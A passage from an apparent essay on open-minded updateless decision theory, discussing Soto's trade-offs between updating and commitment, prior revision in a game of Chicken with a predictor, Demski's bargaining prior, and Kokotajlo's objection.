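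Soto argues that every choice of starting point has drawbacks. Between updating on everything and updating on nothing lie countless policies that use some facts and ignore others. These policies don't form a single scale, since an agent who ignores only a coin toss is neither more nor less updateless than one who ignores only a digit of pi. Each fact an agent uses helps her respond to her circumstances, but may also give others a way to steer her. In a game of Chicken, a driver who always responds to what the other driver does will never crash, but anyone who knows this about her will drive straight at her and expect her to swerve.

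It doesn't help Alice to learn everything and then decide which facts to use. If that decision depends on what she has learned, others can use it to steer her, and if it doesn't, she is being updateless about the facts she ignores. Soto expects agents with different priors to differ on which facts they update on, and sees open-mindedness as one way of choosing among partial commitments that doesn't remove the trade-off. At *c* = 5%, an updateless Alice makes a risky bet, with a 95% chance of losing nothing and a 5% chance of losing 10, while an updating agent accepts a certain loss of 1.

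One commenter objects that an updateless agent never has to avoid information, because for her, learning means reacting to news as her past self would have wanted. Soto agrees that she can learn whatever she likes. The trade-off is about which facts she lets her actions depend on, and her past self had to decide this using whatever beliefs it happened to have.

### A prior that no earlier self held

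Once Alice has rewritten her prior, she is no longer doing what her earlier self would have planned, because that self gave the crazy predictor no probability. The figure *c* is what the present Alice thinks her earlier self should have believed, and it belongs to a logical ancestor, not a real one. In a comment on Demski's 2024 essay, one of the three who proposed open-mindedness says that reflection on how to set priors can also justify a revision, even if no new possibility has come up. Meacham's rule has an agent act on her initial credences, whereas open-mindedness has her act on the credences she now thinks she should have started with.

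Demski's bargaining proposal departs even further from anyone's actual beliefs, because it has the agent act on probabilities that neither she nor any predecessor has ever held. The policy it selects is optimal under some prior, but *Geometric UDT* distinguishes this "fair" prior, which results from the bargain, from the "honest" prior that expresses what the agent believes.

Subjunctive dependence doesn't tie Alice to her original prior either. The normal predictor forecasts what she would do if she saw him dare. If she would rewrite her prior at that point, an accurate forecast has to include the rewriting. His move depends on how she would reason now, whether or not she is open to revising her prior. The fact that he models her doesn't justify one way of reasoning over the other.

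The earlier Alice could have known that she hadn't thought of everything. If she did, she had grounds to defer to a later self who had thought of more, so loyalty to that earlier self would not be a better reason to keep the old prior. A closed-minded agent that follows the plan to the letter may well be doing something the plan's maker would have been glad to see corrected.

Kokotajlo is suspicious of reconstructing a prior, because it assumes that an agent can remove what she has observed and keep what she has worked out by reasoning. One reply is that every theory that needs a prior over logical facts has this difficulty. That is a fair reply about mathematics, but a similar difficulty arises in Chicken, where no mathematics is in doubt. When the predictor dares, he reminds Alice that crazy predictors are possible and also gives her evidence that he is one. Under open-minded updatelessness,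 she must accept the reminder and disregard the evidence. If she then decides that *c* should have been 9%, she drives on and crashes, and if she decides on 11%, she swerves and loses 1. She had never held either figure before, and she may not use what she has just seen to choose between them.
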